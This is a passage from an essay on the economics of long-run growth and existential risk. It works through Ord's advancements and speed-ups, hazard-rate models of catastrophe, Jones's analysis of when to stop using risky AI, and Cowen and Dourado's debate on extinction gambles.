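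A speed-up makes history run γ times as fast, so the curve v(t) becomes v(γt). With γ = 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. If η is 1, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, permanently raising the growth rate from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent is a speed-up of this size.

### Does the end date move?

Suppose first that humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid. An advancement skips the next δt years, which are worth about v₀δt, where v₀ is the present value per year. At the other end it adds δt years at about the final value, v_τ. Everything in between is the same, so the gain is approximately

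(v_τ − v₀)δt.

A speed-up fits the whole of the original history into τ/γ years. This leaves (1 − 1/γ)τ years before the end date, which people spend at about the final value instead of the average one. The gain is approximately

(v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ.

Suppose progress itself brings the end, for example because humanity eventually discovers a weapon that anyone can make and somebody uses it. An advancement still skips the next δt years, but the end also comes δt sooner, so no extra years make up for the loss of about v₀δt. A speed-up fits the entire future into less time at the same levels of value, which loses v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ.

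Suppose humanity lasts another 1,000 years with a constant population, and value starts at 1 a year. If η = 1 and consumption grows by 1 per cent a year, value rises in a straight line to 11. The average is 6 and the total is 6,000.

| Change | End date stays the same | Progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +10 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent | +50 | −59 |
| Growth of 2 per cent instead of 1 | +5,000 | −3,000 |

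Ord's formulas apply only to small changes, so the last row adds up the curves directly. If the end date is fixed, value rises from 1 to 21 over the 1,000 years and the total is 11,000. If humanity instead ends when value reaches 11, that happens after 500 years and the total is only 3,000. Everyone alive in those 500 years is better off than people would have been on the slower path, but humanity ends 500 years earlier.

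In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord compares an advancement that also brings humanity's end forward to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall. Ord thinks economists have overlooked this problem because their models usually assume an endless future, in which there is always more of the curve to bring forward. Someone who discounts future welfare could still favour such an advancement, because they would give the early gains more weight than the later loss. Cowen cannot use this defence because he rejects that kind of discounting.

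Ord does not claim that progress is bad, only that its value depends on how humanity ends, which nobody knows. If p is the probability that the end date is fixed, a one-year advancement has an expected value of

p·v_τ − v₀,

which is positive when p is greater than v₀/v_τ. In the example, a probability above one in eleven is enough. Growth of 2 per cent instead of 1 needs a probability above 37.5 per cent, because the possible loss is so much larger.

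*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* offers a defence along these lines. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably confined to one planet, badly governed and short-lived, so its future held less value than that of a civilisation that lasted until an outside event ended it. If both endings are equally likely, more value is at stake when the end date is fixed, which is the case where progress helps. According to the essay, this conclusion could fail if self-destruction were 15 times as likely as an outside ending and futures with a fixed end held only 10 times as much value.

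For advancements, though, comparing the total value of each future is a mistake, because an advancement that brings the end forward loses v₀δt whether the civilisation had 200 years left or a million. At odds of 15 to 1 that the end moves forward, an advancement is worthwhile only if humanity's final years would be more than 16 times as valuable as the present. The defence works better for speed-ups. If a self-destructive civilisation would last 200 years, with value rising from 1 to 3, a 1 per cent speed-up loses only 4 units of value, compared with a gain of 50 if the end date is fixed. The speed-up is then worthwhile if the probability of a fixed end is above 7 per cent. If the self-destructive civilisation would also have lasted 1,000 years, that probability would have to be above 54 per cent.

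### Speed-ups that would have happened anyway

If humanity has a long future, speed-ups are worth much more than advancements, but Ord doubts that people can cause many speed-ups. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. Historians disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened elsewhere if it had not started where it did. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a speed-up because people invented it only once.

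Suppose a reform speeds up progress by 1 per cent today, but somebody else would have introduced it 20 years later. After those 20 years humanity progresses at the same pace either way, so the reform has put it ahead by 1 per cent of 20 years, or about ten weeks. In the example with a fixed end date, this is worth 2 units instead of 50. Evidence that countries' growth leads fade suggests something similar, because a temporary lead in growth has only a level effect, which is an advancement.

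Large advancements are also hard to achieve. Ord estimates that bringing all progress forward by a year might take something like a year's work from everyone alive. He compares advancements with reducing the risk of extinction, which multiplies the value of the entire future. If humanity could otherwise expect to last a million years, a one-year advancement is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving near-term dangers. In the 1,000-year example, raising that chance from 80 to 81 per cent would do 7.5 times as much good as a one-year advancement.

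### Could growth make humanity safer?

Humanity may have no fixed end date, and reaching some level of technology may not make its end certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a hazard rate, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins human life. If the hazard rates for all future years add up to X, the probability of never having such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

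Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the hazard adds up to 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 4.9 per cent. A society that stops progressing in the middle of this stage faces the same hazard every year, so it eventually has a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining that the world keeps going back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time.

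This requires a safer stage to come later. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, though faster growth may bring it sooner. In one scenario in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rises slowly, with the logarithm of consumption, but the yearly risks still add up without limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the hazard may fall because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a government decides each year how much consumption to give up. At first people are poor and the government spends nothing on safety, so new technology raises the hazard. As people get richer, the government spends more and more on safety, and the hazard falls. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that inequality first rises and then falls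 as countries develop.

The curve falls fast enough only if η is above 1. The government should give up consumption until the last 1 per cent given up is worth as much as the safety gained. When η is above 1, an extra 1 per cent of consumption adds less and less welfare as people get richer, while the value of surviving approaches a ceiling, so the government accepts smaller and smaller hazards, which add up to a finite total. When η is exactly 1, the hazard shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and its sum grows without limit, as the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. When η is below 1, the hazard never falls below some positive level.

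This is a problem for the argument from compounding, because a lasting growth advantage outweighs every early sacrifice only if η is at most 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a catastrophe is eventually certain at exactly those values of η if the government discounts the future at any positive rate.

With η at 1.5, growth at 2 per cent and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, they calculate that humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would skip ten years of hazard and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a million-year future, this increase is worth roughly as much as 11,000 extra years. By Ord's formula, the higher living standards from the same leap are worth roughly ten extra years.

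A stockpile of nuclear weapons creates danger every year that it exists, so moving quickly to a safer world reduces the total risk. But technology may be most dangerous while people are developing it. An experiment that might release a new pathogen, for example, may be equally dangerous whenever people do it. Faster growth would then only bring the danger forward, while stopping before the experiment would avoid it. If several such experiments are riskier when people do them at the same time, faster growth increases the total risk.

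Another weakness is that safety may not depend on wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology becomes more dangerous over time while protective policies improve independently of wealth. If the danger rises in proportion to √t, where t is time, the policies reduce the hazard fast enough for long-run survival to be possible. If it rises in proportion to t^1.5, catastrophe is certain because safety does not keep up with growth.

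There is some evidence that richer societies pay more for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending on health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health care mostly protects the people who buy it. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues in his *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), published by the Australian Treasury, that humanity's survival is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only a small part of the benefit, so every government has reason to leave them to others. If he is right, the hazard will fall later and more slowly than it does under the ideal government in the model.

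According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model made risk depend on consumption, when the worst risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version addresses this by making risk depend on technology, but it still assumes that spending on safety can outpace the danger. In a further version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both living standards and the chance of survival, but above it people have to choose between them.

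### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, whose work on research and growth supports level effects, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when a society should stop using advanced AI if the technology raises growth but might kill everyone. He finds that the answer depends largely on the curvature of utility.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a technology raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society can stop at any time, after which consumption stays constant and the risk disappears. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. With one more year of growth, people gain 10 per cent of consumption in every later year and lose 1 per cent of the value of all those years, so they should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

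| η | Years until society should stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

At η = 1, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 6.7 years' consumption, so society keeps accepting extinction risk for faster growth for decades. At η = 2, the value rises from 6 to 13, and society soon stops because people have more to lose. Jones reports the same pattern, finding a one-in-three chance of extinction acceptable at η = 1 but much less risk acceptable at η = 2 or above.

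He finds that the caution holds even when technology produces unlimited consumption. With the numbers in the example, people with an η of 2 would accept at most a 14 per cent chance of extinction in return for unlimited consumption, because welfare has a ceiling and they are already close to it. With an η of 1, they would accept any risk short of certainty. Anyone who uses an η of 1 to show that growth outweighs every sacrifice therefore also has to accept very large gambles with extinction.

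### Dourado's gamble and the meaning of "sustainable"

In the Cato Unbound exchange, Eli Dourado asked Cowen to consider an action with a 50 per cent chance of immediately tripling the world's wealth and a 50 per cent chance of destroying civilisation. The action would raise expected wealth by half, but Dourado expected Cowen to refuse it.

A utilitarian would also refuse the gamble. If η is 1 and a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, tripling consumption raises yearly welfare from 6 to about 7.1, far too little to justify an even chance of losing everything. The gamble becomes acceptable only when the chance of ruin is below about 15 per cent, or 10 per cent if η is 2.

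The gamble is harder for Cowen to refuse if the prize is a higher growth rate. Suppose that success means growth of 2 per cent for ever instead of 1. At η = 1, the faster path's total welfare approaches twice the slower one's as the future gets longer, so a utilitarian who does not discount would accept almost a 50 per cent chance of extinction. The instruction to maximise growth does not settle whether to take the gamble, because an extinct society has no growth rate. If extinction counted as zero growth, a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of extinction would average 1 per cent growth and, under that instruction, be as good as playing safe.

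Cowen replied that he does not maximise the expected value of civilisation and puts "special weight on the costs of extinction". He would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49 in his favour. This is sensible, since someone who accepted that bet ten times in a row would have about one chance in 840 of having anything left. But we can infer little from his refusal about how much special weight he gives extinction. If losing the galaxy counts as K times as bad as doubling it is good, he should refuse whenever K is above 1.04. At odds of 99 to 1, he should refuse only if K is above 99.

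Dourado suggested that society could either refuse every gamble that might end civilisation and be neutral about other risks, or build a degree of caution into Wealth Plus. The first rule is too strict if read literally, since almost any new technology might have some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The second requires somebody to choose the degree of caution. Dourado also asked whether that degree should depend on how many other civilisations exist, because Cowen thinks losing an irreplaceable civilisation is worse than losing a replaceable one.

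Cowen answers that in practice growth and stability rarely conflict, because good institutions improve both. That may be true of most policies, such as better courts, but it gives no guidance about a technology that raises both growth and the hazard rate. Leigh suggests that governments ask how each frontier technology affects the hazard rate as well as output.

The word "sustainable" in Cowen's rule has to cover growth's effect on survival. A limit on yearly risk is not enough, because a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and no chance of surviving for ever. A path has no long-run growth rate if nobody survives to the long run, so sustainable growth must mean growth on which the human-caused hazard falls quickly enough for its total over all time to stay finite. If the hazard started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century,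 humanity would have about an 87 per cent chance of never suffering human-caused extinction.

Paths that meet this condition could differ in their chances of survival. Suppose one offers 2 per cent growth and an 87 per cent chance of survival, while another offers 1.5 per cent growth and a 95 per cent chance. Both are sustainable, so Cowen's rule favours the faster one. For someone who adds up welfare over a very long future, the faster path is also better if η is 1, because its lead in welfare keeps growing. If η is 2, welfare on both paths approaches the same upper limit, so the safer path is better.
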